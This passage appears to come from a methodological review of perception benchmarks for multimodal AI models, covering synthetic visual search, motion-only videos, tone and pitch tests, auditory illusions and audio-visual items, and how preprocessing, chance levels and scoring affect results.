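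Kanade and Ganu (2025) built a similar suite, *Do You See Me*, with 1,758 pictures and 2,612 questions. Its seven tasks include counting shapes that overlap, reading letters that barely stand out from the background, choosing the pattern that completes a partial outline, and finding an exact match among slightly altered copies. The program that makes these copies can swap a shape, turn it by 5, 25 or 50 degrees, or stretch it. Five of the seven tasks also have a version with solid objects under realistic lighting. Seven people averaged 96.49%, and the best of eight models averaged about 50%. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and five open models, all now well behind the leading systems.

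That 50% partly reflects how Kanade and Ganu built the suite, since they set the range of difficulty in advance by finding where GPT-4o began to fail often. How scores change with difficulty is more informative. On the matching task, the gap between people and the closed models grew from 12 points on items people rated easy to 45 points on items they rated hard.

Solid versions of the tasks give mixed evidence on whether flat drawings are hard for models because they are unfamiliar. In *Do You See Me*, models counted solid shapes markedly better than flat ones, and Kanade and Ganu suggest that training on real scenes helped. But when Ghosh and colleagues made solid versions of six Percept-V tasks, the two models they tested still did poorly on most of them. Solid objects also differ from flat ones in shading, overlap and apparent size, so neither comparison isolates familiarity.

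### Search displays

In a search display, the program either includes one target among other items or leaves it out, and the correct answer depends only on whether the target is there. The evaluator varies the number of items, called the set size. Psychologists have used these displays for decades because the time people take reveals something about how they search. A red T among black Ts seems to pop out, and people find it about as quickly among 32 letters as among four. A red T among red Ls and black Ts takes longer to find with every added letter, because neither colour nor shape alone identifies it.

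In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) gave both kinds of display to five models, one of them in two modes. The 400 displays had set sizes of 4, 8, 16 or 32, with 25 displays for each combination of conditions. A single answer from a model has no meaningful reaction time, so Wick counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that some models generate before they answer. She compared the results with 75,910 published human trials from 9 or 10 observers.

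Every model was perfect at finding the red T among black Ts. With 32 letters in the harder display, GPT-4o scored 50% and OpenAI's o4-mini 54%, where chance was 50%. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models in the study, both scored 98%. When the target was present, GPT-5.5 used about 5 more tokens for each extra letter in the harder display and almost no more in the easy one, so its token use followed the human pattern. More crowded displays also contained more small letters to make out, so Wick tested whether this explained the extra tokens by blurring the letters while keeping the layout and colours. GPT-5.5 used no fewer tokens on sharp displays than on mildly blurred ones, so poor resolution doesn't explain the increase.

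One of the reported differences between GPT-5.5 and people does not hold across the study. People need more extra time per item when the target is absent (25.7 milliseconds) than when it is present (9.2), since they must check more of the display before saying no. GPT-5.5 showed the reverse, using 2.9 extra tokens per letter with the target absent and 5.0 with it present. But when Wick removed colour and hid a black T among black Ls, GPT-5.5 used 12.5 extra tokens per letter with the target absent and 3.8 with it present, the same order as people. The reversal may therefore be due to the coloured display rather than to how the model searches in general.

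Token counts are also useless for a model that hardly generates any. Claude Opus 4.8, which sets its own reasoning length, used three or four tokens on every display of black Ts and Ls and got them all right. Its weakness appeared only in a task with short bars. It was right in 51 of 100 cases when all the bars were vertical and the question was whether any was tilted, but in 96 when all were tilted and the question was whether any was vertical. GPT-5.5 got every item right in both versions but used a median of 241 tokens in the first and 69 in the second. Wick acknowledges that the wording changed along with the picture. Asking "Are all the bars at the same angle?" in both versions would remove that difference.

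### Grouping displays

Grouping displays test which items an observer treats as belonging together. They draw on Gestalt psychology, the study of how people organise what they see into wholes. The numbers a program uses to draw a display do not always determine the correct answer. For example, if a model must choose the odd one out among three coloured squares, the evaluator needs to know which two colours people find most alike.

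Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, took such answers from published experiments instead of testing new participants. Their 45 models comprised 15 image encoders and 30 models that answer in text, 23 of them closed. Each model had four tasks:

- choosing the odd colour in 120 sets of three squares
- counting the colours in 40 scatterplots
- naming 80 black silhouettes from a list of 16 objects
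- choosing the odd object in 500 sets of three photographs

Only the two colour tasks are low-semantic. On the odd-colour task, a model could agree with people 35% of the time by always choosing the same position, slightly more than the 33% expected from random guessing. GPT-5.4-Pro reached 76.7% and Claude Sonnet 5 70.8%, but Claude Opus 4.7 got 35.0%, no better than a fixed choice. On the colour-counting task, the 30 models that answer in text scored between 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 75% (GPT-5.4-Pro). That task used only 40 scatterplots, so the margin of error on its scores can be as large as 15 points.

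The claim in the title rests on the silhouette results. The ten people in the original experiment named 71.9% of the silhouettes correctly, and 34 of the 45 models did better. Athreya and Malladi then used error consistency (κ) to compare the models' mistakes with people's. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.489. Only four of the 34 more accurate models reached that level, led by Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.589. The image encoder SigLIP named 83.8% correctly with a κ of 0.365, while the older LLaVA-1.5-7B was less accurate, at 70.0%, but had a higher κ of 0.452.

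As in the *LAION-C* experiment, some models were highly accurate without making human-like errors. Across all 45 models, however, the more accurate ones tended to be somewhat more consistent with people (the rank correlation between accuracy and κ was 0.38). The paper's title describes individual cases such as SigLIP better than the overall trend. Silhouettes of bears and bicycles show nameable objects, so this result may not carry over to plain colours or textures.

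### Pictures that exist only in motion

If a word made of black and white speckles lies on a background of similar speckles, nobody can read it in a still frame. If the speckles inside the letters drift one way and those outside drift the other way, people see the word at once, because they group things that move together. Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, built a video test called SpookyBench on this effect. At time t, a pixel at position (x, y) takes its value from one of two fixed noise patterns:

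- N₁(x, y + vt) if the pixel lies inside the hidden shape
- N₂(x, y − vt) if it lies outside

Here v is the speed of the drift, and the pattern wraps round at the edge of the picture. The correct answer is known because the program starts from the outline of a chosen word or object. The experimenters varied the size of the speckles from one to three pixels and the proportion of white ones from 10% to 90%. The 451 videos consist of 210 words, 184 objects and 57 moving scenes. The scenes use a slightly different method in which the brighter parts of a depth map drift and the rest stays still.

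Each clip in the test shows something nameable only when its frames are viewed in sequence. Six people identified about 98% of the content, while all 29 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, scored 0%. The models had to name the content in their own words, so the test requires recognition as well as sensitivity to motion. A simpler first step would be to ask about an attribute, such as whether the speckles on the left are drifting up or down.

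Upadhyay and colleagues conclude from several results that the design of current models prevents them from extracting patterns carried by motion. Four models still scored 0% at frame rates from 1 to 30 per second, and two models scored 0% even after training on 400 of the videos. But when the experimenters used a standard program to find the edges of the moving regions and drew them onto each frame, GPT-4o's score rose to 59.1% and Qwen2-VL-7B's to 51.5%.

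The zero scores are convincing, but these controls don't establish the cause. A video at 30 frames per second may lose most of its frames in the model's software before it reaches the encoder. Many models also shrink each frame, and reducing a frame from 960 pixels wide to 336 would blend the smallest speckles into grey. Training can't restore information lost in preprocessing, so the failure to learn could come from either the preprocessing or the model. Drawing the edges onto the frames avoids both problems, because a thick outline survives shrinking and is visible in a single frame. The results show that the complete systems could not read these videos, but a claim about model design would need a record of what reached the encoder.

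### Faults that look like blindness

Resizing is the easiest of these faults to overlook because the evaluator sees the original file, while the model may receive a resized copy. Suppose a picture 1,344 pixels wide contains stripes that repeat every four pixels. If the software shrinks it to 336 pixels wide by averaging, each repetition becomes a single pixel and the model receives plain grey. With an open model, the evaluator can save the picture as it enters the encoder, inspect it, and check that a simple program can still compute the answer from it.

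Researchers can only check indirectly whether pictures are clear enough for a closed model. When Ghosh and colleagues doubled the width and height of all the Percept-V pictures, GPT-5-mini's average score rose only from 54.8% to 55.6%. Halving them reduced it to 41.2%. They take the first result as a sign that clarity was not the problem. But if the service shrinks large pictures to a standard size, doubling the dimensions may not change what the model receives. BlindTest's use of three image sizes has the same weakness. A better test is to enlarge the important detail within the frame, for example by cropping the empty margins, and see whether the score rises.

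Patch boundaries can make small details harder for a model to detect. In the smallest BlindTest pictures, the narrowest gap between two separate circles is less than 3 pixels, while many encoders cut the picture into square patches 14 pixels wide. The gap may lie within one patch or across the border between two. Kanade and Ganu found that accuracy on their matching task dropped sharply as the shapes shrank towards the size of one patch. An evaluator can check for boundary effects by moving the whole drawing a few pixels at a time, up to the width of a patch, and repeating the question. If the answers change with the drawing's position, the boundaries are probably affecting them. If accuracy is low at every position but recovers when the drawing is larger, the encoder probably loses fine detail wherever it falls.

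Compression does the most damage to stimuli that look least like photographs. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards fine variation that people rarely notice, but a faint noise pattern may consist of exactly that variation. Video formats save space by predicting each frame from its neighbours, which works poorly for fine moving speckles. An evaluator should store still pictures in a lossless format such as PNG, and decode every video after encoding to confirm that a program can still recover the answer. An online service may compress the files again after upload. To estimate this risk, the evaluator can send lossless and lightly compressed copies of the same items. If light compression changes the score much, the items are too fragile for a service whose processing is unknown.

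Frame sampling can remove motion from a video. When Upadhyay and colleagues showed three people their videos at lower frame rates, accuracy fell from 95.6% at 30 frames per second to 59.4% at 10, 12.8% at 5 and zero at 1. A model that receives one frame per second is therefore being tested on something these people couldn't do either. An evaluator can find out which frames a closed model receives by numbering every frame of a test clip in large digits and asking the model to list the numbers. If it lists 1, 31 and 61 for a clip at 30 frames per second, it is probably receiving one frame per second, and a fair comparison requires showing people the clip at the same rate.

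## Making sounds and what they have shown

Evaluators can synthesise a test sound from a formula or edit an existing recording. Synthesis gives more control and can produce sounds with no nameable content. An edited recording sounds more natural, but listeners can usually still recognise its source, for example a guitar or a voice.

### Building an item

A pure tone has the waveform

s(t) = A sin(2πft)

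Here A is the amplitude, f is the frequency in cycles per second (hertz), and t runs from 0 to the tone's duration, d. An evaluator makes a pitch item from two tones that differ in f, a loudness item from two that differ in A, and a duration item from two that differ in d.

Two tones that differ in only one setting can still differ in other ways. People hear a 100-hertz tone as much quieter than a 1,000-hertz tone of the same amplitude, because human hearing is less sensitive at low frequencies. A long tone also contains more total energy than a short one of the same amplitude. One remedy is to vary the unwanted property at random. If the higher tone has the greater amplitude in half of the pitch items and the smaller amplitude in the other half, a model that always picks the stronger tone scores 50%. Abrupt starts and stops produce clicks, so evaluators fade each tone in and out over about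 a hundredth of a second.

For pitch, the size of the difference is usually expressed in cents:

cents = 1200 × log₂(f₂ / f₁)

A semitone, the step between neighbouring piano keys, is 100 cents. Sun and colleagues put the just-noticeable difference (JND) in pitch for typical adults at 10 to 20 cents. They use contrasts of a semitone, such as 1,000 against 1,059 hertz, which is five to ten times the JND. Their duration contrasts of 30–50% are two to five times the JND for duration.

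Editing a recording takes more care. Playing it at double speed halves its length but also raises its pitch by an octave. The software that Sun and colleagues released with SonicBench can change pitch with a phase vocoder, which breaks the sound into short overlapping pieces, shifts their frequencies and rebuilds it at the original length. This can blur the start of a note or add a metallic quality. If the evaluator edits only one of the two clips, a model could find the right answer by detecting the damage. Shifting one clip up by half a semitone and the other down by the same amount would damage both equally.

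Loudness is easier to edit because you only have to multiply the waveform by a constant. But if the result exceeds the largest value the file can store, the peaks become flat and the sound gains new high frequencies. Turning the quieter clip down is safer than turning the louder one up.

### What reaches the encoder

As with images, the signal a model receives may differ from the one in the evaluator's file. Sun and colleagues examined the encoders of eight models, five of which use a version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Whisper takes one channel of sound at 16,000 samples per second. A digital recording can only represent frequencies below half its sampling rate, so Whisper receives nothing above 8,000 hertz.

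Suppose an evaluator asks which of two tones, at 9,000 and 12,000 hertz, is higher. Good resampling software removes both, so the model receives silence. Poor software folds them down to 7,000 and 4,000 hertz (16,000 minus the original frequency), which reverses their order. A model that correctly compares the tones in the converted file would then get the item wrong.

Mixing two channels into one can remove the information needed to answer questions about a sound's location. A tone in only the left channel becomes identical to the same tone in only the right channel. People also use small delays between the channels to locate sounds, and mixing turns such a delay into a change in loudness. For example, a delay of half a millisecond is half a cycle of a 1,000-hertz tone, so the two channels cancel and the tone disappears.

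Software that rescales every file to a standard level makes two tones of different loudness equally loud if they are in separate files. SonicBench avoids this by joining both clips into one file.

With an open model, an evaluator can save and measure the waveform that enters the encoder. With a closed service, the evaluator has to check indirectly, for example by putting a different spoken word in each channel and asking for a transcript. If the transcript contains only one of the words, the service may have discarded a channel. A transcript with both words doesn't establish that the model received stereo sound, because the service may have mixed the channels together.

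### Twelve attributes in edited recordings

SonicBench has 100 recognition items and 100 comparison items for each of its 12 attributes. Each recognition item uses one 4-second clip, and each comparison item uses two, separated by half a second of silence. Every question has two options. Sun and colleagues tested 36 systems, counting a few models twice because they can run with or without written reasoning.

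Three people answered a sample of 240 items and averaged 91%. The best system, Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, scored 72%, and about half of the systems scored close to 50%. A few scored far lower, one of them only 3%, because they often gave no valid answer. The table shows the percentage correct for each attribute, with both kinds of task combined:

| Attribute | People | Qwen3-Omni | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-Audio |
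|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 93 | 87 | 77 | 71 |
| Brightness (share of high frequencies) | 93 | 88 | 79 | 73 |
| Loudness | 87 | 75 | 63 | 52 |
| Velocity (how hard a note is struck) | 83 | 57 | 57 | 54 |
| Duration | 92 | 77 | 68 | 49 |
| Tempo | 87 | 65 | 59 | 50 |
| Direction (front or back) | 83 | 51 | 49 | 50 |
| Distance | 80 | 51 | 51 | 55 |
| Reverberation (echo from a room) | 100 | 68 | 55 | 50 |
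| Texture | 100 | 99 | 94 | 90 |
| Timbre (which instrument) | 97 | 73 | 75 | 46 |
| Counting | 100 | 82 | 71 | 67 |

None of the 36 systems exceeded 60% on velocity, direction or distance. People also did worst on these three attributes, although Sun and colleagues describe their items as trivially easy for people. Front and back are hard to tell apart without turning one's head, because a sound from either reaches both ears at almost the same time. The main remaining cue is how the head and outer ears filter the sound. That cue can survive mixing to one channel, and encoder readouts did better than chance on single direction clips, so the loss of stereo probably doesn't fully explain the systems' low scores.

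The velocity questions also have problems. In a sample item from Sun and colleagues, the model must classify the velocity as fast or slow, then determine whether the note was struck hard or softly, and then answer "high" or "low". Striking a note harder makes it both louder and brighter, but the SonicBench software normalises the level of incoming clips. If it did so for these items, it removed loudness, one of the two main cues.

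The near-perfect texture scores come from questions about backgrounds such as rain, fire and crowds, which have familiar names. (A more detailed table in the paper lists these scores under timbre, so the labels are probably swapped in one of the tables.) Most of the other clips are also ordinary. The pitch, brightness, loudness and velocity questions use instrument notes from NSynth, a collection of four-second notes that some developers train on. The tempo questions use drum performances, and the distance questions use recorded speech. SonicBench therefore tests how well models judge the attributes of sounds more directly than it tests how they handle unfamiliar sounds.

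### Comparing two sounds

Sun and colleagues report that people did better when comparing two clips than when judging one, scoring 97% against 77% for loudness, 100% against 83% for duration and 100% against 87% for pitch. Comparison did not consistently help models. It raised Qwen3-Omni's score for loudness (80% against 70%) but lowered it for pitch (83% against 90%), reverberation (52% against 83%) and counting (65% against 99%).

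Part of the human advantage probably comes from the cut-offs in the recognition questions. A clip counts as loud above −15 LUFS, and few people know what that level sounds like. LUFS is a unit broadcasters use for average loudness relative to the largest signal a file can hold. The human sample is also small, with ten items and three people for each attribute and task, so 97% against 77% means 29 correct answers against 23.

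Qwen3-Omni usually recognised whether a single clip had an echo, but was close to chance when comparing the reverberation of two clips. Unfamiliar cut-offs can't explain this gap. The model may have trouble keeping the clips apart, comparing them, or matching the result to the answer "first" or "second".

Written reasoning made little difference. Of the three models that Sun and colleagues tested with it on and off, only Xiaomi's MiMo-Audio improved noticeably, from 59% to 64%. Without reasoning, it chose option A on more than 90% of the counting items, even when the experimenters reversed the options. Reasoning made this less frequent and raised its counting score from 50% to 75%. That gain accounts for about 2 of the 5 points (25 ÷ 12). In one duration item, the model wrote that it had timed the sound at about 2.5 seconds. The measurement was wrong, so reasoning from it led the model to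 choose the wrong side of the 2.4-second cut-off.

### Plain sounds and large differences

In *Probing Audio-Visual Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models through the Lens of Audio*, Gong, Feng and colleagues (2026) test models with much larger differences than those in SonicBench. Their DeafTest has four listening tasks with two options each, and they named it after BlindTest, the set of shape tasks that inspired it. They also ask whether DeafTest scores track wider audio-visual ability.

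| Task | Smallest possible difference | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is louder? | 10 decibels | 100 | 100 | 60 | 58 |
| Which is higher? | one octave | 98 | 86 | 52 | 58 |
| Which is longer? | 1 second | 99 | 80 | 84 | 57 |
| How many sounds? | not stated | 69 | 60 | 81 | 50 |

Most differences are far larger than these minimums. For loudness, Gong and colleagues draw the quieter sound from 30 to 60 decibels and the louder one from 70 to 100, though only the gap between the two values matters in a digital file. For pitch, the lower sound is between 100 and 500 hertz and the higher one between 1,000 and 2,000. For duration, the shorter sound lasts 1 to 3 seconds and the longer one 4 to 6.

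On the comparison items of SonicBench, Sun and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Omni at 73% for loudness, 60% for pitch and 54% for duration. The model scored 100%, 86% and 80% on the corresponding DeafTest tasks. This suggests that it detects these properties coarsely, so a low score on small differences doesn't mean that it detects nothing. The DeafTest sounds are also plainer than the instrument notes in SonicBench, so if plain sounds were the main obstacle, the model should have scored lower on DeafTest. The two suites also differ in their wording and in how they deliver the clips, so a proper test would vary only the size of the difference between sounds.

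The results are less encouraging for counting. The clips contain three to eight clearly separated sounds, and Gong and colleagues say that people can easily score 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on the loudness, pitch and duration tasks but got only 69% on counting, below the older Gemini 1.5 Pro.

All of these are older models, and results of this kind can go out of date quickly. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 52% on pitch, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98%.

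### Pitch from single notes to polyphony

DeafTest and SonicBench require models to say which of two sounds is higher, or whether a single sound is high or low. *PitchBench* has 28 tasks, which also include naming notes, measuring the distance between them and following a melody. The three tasks at the lowest level use one note that varies in loudness and duration. The 23 tasks at the middle level add silence, note sequences, chords and acoustic effects such as vibrato and background noise. At the highest level, models must list the notes of one voice among several, in artificial mixtures and in four-part chorales by Bach.

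The experimenters synthesised the notes with four basic waveforms and 15 instrument sounds. They ran the same recordings through two specialised systems, one built from standard signal-processing formulas and the other a small neural network, Basic Pitch. These provide a useful check, because if a simple program can extract the pitch, the recording must contain it. The scores below are percentages:

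| PitchBench task | Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Audio Flamingo Next | Signal-processing system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a single note | 91.6 | 14.9 | 36.0 | 95.8 |
| Name a note, given a reference note | 96.2 | 58.5 | 13.8 | 98.5 |
| Say which note is higher | 72.7 | 71.2 | 51.5 | 98.5 |
| Give the interval between two notes | 15.7 | 19.5 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Count the notes in a chord | 9.6 | 46.5 | 13.6 | 28.1 |
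| Name a note over background sound | 42.9 | 4.2 | 12.1 | 36.7 |
| Follow a voice in a Bach chorale | 46.4 | 14.2 | 26.8 | 14.7 |
| Mean of all 28 tasks | 53.9 | 19.8 | 18.7 | 73.2 |

Basic Pitch averaged 75.2%. Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus beat both specialised systems on the Bach chorales, so their scores are not an upper limit.

Qwen names individual notes correctly 91.6% of the time, so it should name both notes of a pair correctly about 84% of the time (0.916²) if its errors are independent. It could then work out which note was higher and by how much. Yet it scored only 72.7% when asked which note was higher and 15.7% when asked by how much. This resembles the missing comparison advantage in SonicBench and suggests that the model fails to use information it can report when asked directly.

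Changing only the length of a note gives the clearest evidence about familiarity. Audio Flamingo Next, an open model from Nvidia, correctly named 59.5% of 4-second notes, but only 33.3% at 5 seconds, 28.6% at 15 seconds and 19.0% at 1 second. *PitchBench* reports that the model's training data include NSynth, whose notes all last 4 seconds. Each score is based on 42 recordings, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the difference between 4-second and 1-second notes is too large to be explained that way.

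A 15-second note gives a listener more information than a 4-second one, so difficulty doesn't explain the fall at longer durations. A mismatch with the training data explains it much better. Varying the length of a note is a stronger test of familiarity than comparing pure tones with speech, because the question and the pitches stay the same. However, this is evidence about one model. Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus scored between 85.7% and 90.5% at every length from 1 to 60 seconds, although it fell to 4.8% for 50-millisecond notes.

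Background sound lowered even the strong model's accuracy, from 90.5% on clean notes to 26.2% in white noise and 2.4% with bells. Basic Pitch scored 88.8% across the background-sound task, so most of the notes were still recoverable. Bells are an awkward background, though, because they have pitches of their own, and a model may name a bell's pitch instead of the note's.

The answer format changed some results more than the sound did. *PitchBench* asks for each note as a name such as F#4, as a number on a digital keyboard scale, and as a frequency in hertz, and its main scores count an item as correct if any of the three answers is right. On one set of 42 recordings, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 7.1% when it had to produce the note itself and 58.7% when it chose from five options. Guessing would give 20% on a single question, and having three chances could explain some of the increase, but its size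 suggests that Gemini had partial information about pitch that it could not turn into an exact name. Gemini 3 Flash seems to have defaulted to the standard tuning note, since about three-quarters of its valid letter-name and hertz answers were A4 or 440 hertz.

### When language can help

In *RAIL*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish listening tasks where knowledge of language helps from tasks that depend on the sound alone. The first group includes telling similar words apart and understanding speech through noise, and the second includes identifying isolated speech sounds, naming notes and tracking a beat. They tested 26 models on 5,306 items, 1,170 of which concern what they call auditory processing.

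Median scores were 56–74% on the language-supported tasks and 31–42% on the perceptual ones. The median for locating a sound was 28%, and the best model reached 46%. Jin and colleagues found the gap between the two kinds of task in 18 of the 26 models and attributed it to training that relies heavily on text.

Their explanation is plausible, but the tasks differ in other ways. Deciding whether two words are the same has two possible answers, while identifying a time signature has five in their sample item. Naming notes is also hard for most people, and the language-supported group includes some musical questions, such as which instrument plays the melody. Assuming four options per question, correcting for guessing lowers 74% to 65% and 42% to 23%. Different chance levels are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but they make its size uncertain.

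Scores also depend on the scoring rule. Jin and colleagues scored answers both by exact match and with another language model that accepted paraphrases. On the auditory tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.3% by exact match and 62.1% with the more lenient model judge, while GPT-4o-Audio scored 32.4% and 51.1%. The gains came from accepting answers that did not match the required text, not from better hearing. One sample item in the paper also gives a correct answer that is not among its options, although this may be a mistake in the paper rather than in the test.

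Memory tasks showed a similar contrast. Two Gemini models scored 100% on remembering the order of spoken words and numbers, but no model scored above 60% on other sound patterns, such as the number of different voices in a clip. Voices and tones are harder to put into words than a spoken list, which can be stored as text.

People did better than every model at auditory processing overall, although six models beat them on the average of all five abilities in RAIL. Jin and colleagues collected answers from 24 people on 640 items, with two to five people answering each item.

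An evaluator could isolate the effect of language more cleanly by playing speech backwards. Reversal makes the words unrecognisable but keeps the duration, average level and overall mix of frequencies. The evaluator could ask which of two clips is louder, using the same pairs forwards and backwards. If the model did much worse on the reversed pairs, the loss of recognisable words would be a more likely cause than difficulty comparing loudness. Reversal also changes how each sound starts and fades, so some of the drop could still come from that change.

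### Natural sounds that models may rarely hear

Unfamiliar sounds can be natural. *WoW-Bench* (2025) uses the calls of marine mammals, and Sun and colleagues list pitch, duration and timbre among the attributes it covers. Whale and dolphin calls are presumably much rarer in training data than speech or music, but they still carry some meaning, since a model may recognise the species and wildlife programmes contain plenty of narrated examples.

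Whale calls could help show whether models score low on a sound because it is rare or because it lacks content. An evaluator could ask the same pitch question about whale calls, sung vowels and pure tones, with the same difference in pitch. If models scored low only on the whale calls, rarity would be the better explanation.

Natural calls, however, are harder to control. The pitch of a call often glides, other animals may call at the same time, and underwater noise can hide part of the sound. The evaluator has to measure the correct answer from the recording instead of calculating it from a formula. If two measuring programs disagree about which call is higher, the evaluator should drop the item.

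### Human errors as the target

In all the tests so far, the correct answer describes the signal, but in an auditory illusion that description can differ from what people hear. If a sound contains only frequencies of 400, 600 and 800 hertz, people usually hear a pitch of 200 hertz. A model's answer that the sound contains no 200-hertz tone would describe the signal correctly but would not predict what a person would hear.

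Kim, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Auditory Illusion Benchmark for Large Audio Language Models*, score both kinds of answer. They collected 10,385 examples of ten illusions and 4,444 matched controls, which resemble the illusions but do not produce the false impression. One measure, human-likeness accuracy (HLA), is the share of answers that match what most people reported. Another, reality alignment (RA), is the share that match the physical signal. Their difference is the illusion susceptibility index:

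ISI = HLA − RA

Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly described the signal on three illusions that arise from the physics of sound or the workings of the ear, with an HLA of 0.261, an RA of 0.739 and an ISI of −0.478. On the other seven, where musical or linguistic expectations also play a part, its HLA was 0.707, its RA 0.322 and its ISI 0.385. One of these is phonemic restoration, in which people hear a complete word although noise has replaced part of it. Kim and colleagues suggest that Gemini's human-like answers come from knowledge of language and music rather than from hearing as people do.

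A high ISI is not enough to show human-like hearing. A model that always gave the answer that fits the illusion would have an average ISI of 0.799, but it would get only 11% of the controls right for the three physical illusions. Audio Flamingo 3 had the highest average ISI of the models, at 0.455, and got 57.4% of the controls right, compared with about 45% for random guessing. Some of its apparent susceptibility to the illusions may therefore be a preference for certain answers.

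The human reference in this benchmark is simpler than real human hearing. Kim and colleagues recruited 20 people with absolute pitch, the ability to name notes without a reference, so that trouble naming notes would not affect the results. They counted the majority answer as the human answer and kept only illusions that worked on these listeners. People score 1.0 by definition, even if individuals disagreed. Error consistency (κ) would show whether a model differs from people more than people differ from each other.

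Rewording the questions lowered Qwen2-Audio's ISI on the physical illusions from −0.541 to −1.0 and raised its control score from 72.7% to 100%. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a purely physical reading of the sound. But these questions have two options, so if always giving the illusion-consistent answer gets 11% of the controls right, always giving the opposite answer gets 89%. A model could therefore get most of that perfect score by repeating one answer per illusion, regardless of the sound.

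## Testing sound and image together: AVI-Bench-PriSe

An evaluator can also test whether an omni-modal model combines sight and hearing. AVI-Bench-PriSe, the low-semantic part of AVI-Bench, includes questions meant to require both senses. "PriSe" is short for "primitive sensation". Wang and colleagues made 2,090 items for this part, more than a third of the benchmark, on properties such as colour, volume, texture and geometry.

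### What the suite contains

| Kind of item | Number | Answer options | Published chance level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 502 | 342 items with four, 120 with three, 40 counting | 29.66 |
| Still image | 620 | not itemised | 26.70 (with video) |
| Video | 580 | not itemised | 26.70 (with images) |
| Joint sound and picture | 388 | 160 items with six, 34 with eight, 194 with three | 24.63 |

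The project page, *Toward Human-like Audio-Visual Intelligence of Omni-MLLMs* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), shows one video item and one joint item. In the video item, the model has to identify the object whose area has not changed, which is the square. A single frame shows how large each shape is but not whether it is growing, so the model has to compare frames. It also has to receive enough of them, because if another shape grew and then shrank back, the first and last frames alone would show no change in that shape or the square.

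The joint question is "Which object produces sound first?", and the answer is the cube. The sound-only and still-image questions each use one signal, as in the earlier examples of the two tones and the two bumpy patches. Wang and colleagues added options such as "same" and "not sure" to some of the benchmark's questions to make the results more reliable.

One group of annotators made all the pictures, sounds and videos offline, following examples from a second group. The second group reviewed the work after the first 10% and again after each further 25%, and discarded items that weren't good enough. No language model helped to write or check the items.

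The review process is careful, but the paper gives very little detail about the stimuli. It doesn't give the frequencies or levels of the sounds, the length of the clips, the size of the differences or the number of items for each property. An evaluator with access to the files could measure some of this, since Wang and colleagues label every record with a subtask.

Although the files are new, the shapes in them may be familiar. The answers to the two published items are a square and a cube, which models have probably seen many times in training.

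The published chance level for the sound items, 29.66%, does not match the option counts. It means about 149 right answers out of 502. Guessing would get an average of 85.5 of the 342 four-option items and 40 of the 120 three-option items right, so it would also have to get about 23 of the 40 counting items right, which is implausible. If guesses on the counting items were never right, the chance level would be 25%. The true value is probably between 25% and 29.66%.

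### The main scores

The table shows the percentage of items credited to six of the 28 models and to people:

| | Sound only | Images and video | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.11 | 92.30 | 90.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.48 | 62.67 | 16.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.11 | 44.04 | 24.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.51 | 40.13 | 26.80 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 21.12 | 31.51 | 21.13 |
| Baichuan-Omni-7B | 24.70 | 23.56 | 13.40 |
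| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 40.27 | 9.75 |

Only six people took part. A model gets credit for an answer only if it also answers a second, checking question correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score of 36.2% is the simple average of its three scores, so the 388 joint items count as much as the 1,200 images and videos. If every item had equal weight, its score would be about 46%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on the visual items than any other model, but still scored about 30 points lower than people. The published score combines still images with videos, so it doesn't show whether movement made the items harder.

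The sound scores are all near or below chance. Two open models with about 7 billion parameters, Baichuan-Omni and OneLLM, scored 24.70%, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B both did well on the large differences in DeafTest, so a low score here doesn't show that a model can't hear basic differences. The PriSe items may use smaller differences or test properties that DeafTest leaves out, or the stricter scoring may give no credit for some correct answers. Without knowing the sizes of the differences, nobody can tell how much each of these contributed.

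Wang and colleagues conclude that hearing is the weaker sense in most current omni-modal models. Twenty of the 28 models scored higher on the visual items than on the sound items. That comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally difficult. People scored high on both, but this is weak evidence of equal difficulty, because they would do well even if the visual differences were ten times the just-noticeable difference (JND) and the sound differences only three times. A model with coarser perception might detect those visual differences but miss the sound differences.

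The best joint score, 26.80% (104 correct answers out of 388), belongs to Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and generally weaker model than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Guessing would get about 96 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 8, so even the best score is only about one standard deviation above chance. The checking question doesn't explain the low score, because Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same without it.

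Gemini 2.5 Pro got 64 joint items right, nearly four standard deviations below what guessing would produce. It got 72 right if the checking question is ignored, still well below chance. Wang and colleagues take its score as a sign that the model is not robust on unfamiliar audio-visual tasks. But a model that merely failed to perceive the answer and guessed would have scored about 25%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro must have favoured certain wrong answers or failed to give valid ones.

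Options such as "same" and "not sure" could produce this result. If the joint items include these options but they are rarely correct, a model that detects no difference and chooses one of them will score lower than one that picks an object at random. Gemini 2.0 Flash may then have come first because it guessed more often. A count of how often each model chose each option would show whether this happened.

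### What makes an item need both senses

To answer the question about the cube, a model has to identify the objects from the picture, find the first sound, and work out which object made it. The video must therefore link each sound to an object, for example by moving the object as its sound plays. But if every movement has a sound, the first object to move also makes the first sound, so a model could answer correctly without the audio.

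Many audio-visual tests have this weakness. In *DAVE*, Radevski, Popordanoska and colleagues (2025) point out that models can often infer the answers in existing benchmarks from the picture alone. They also object to single overall scores, which don't show whether a model failed at seeing, hearing or matching the two.

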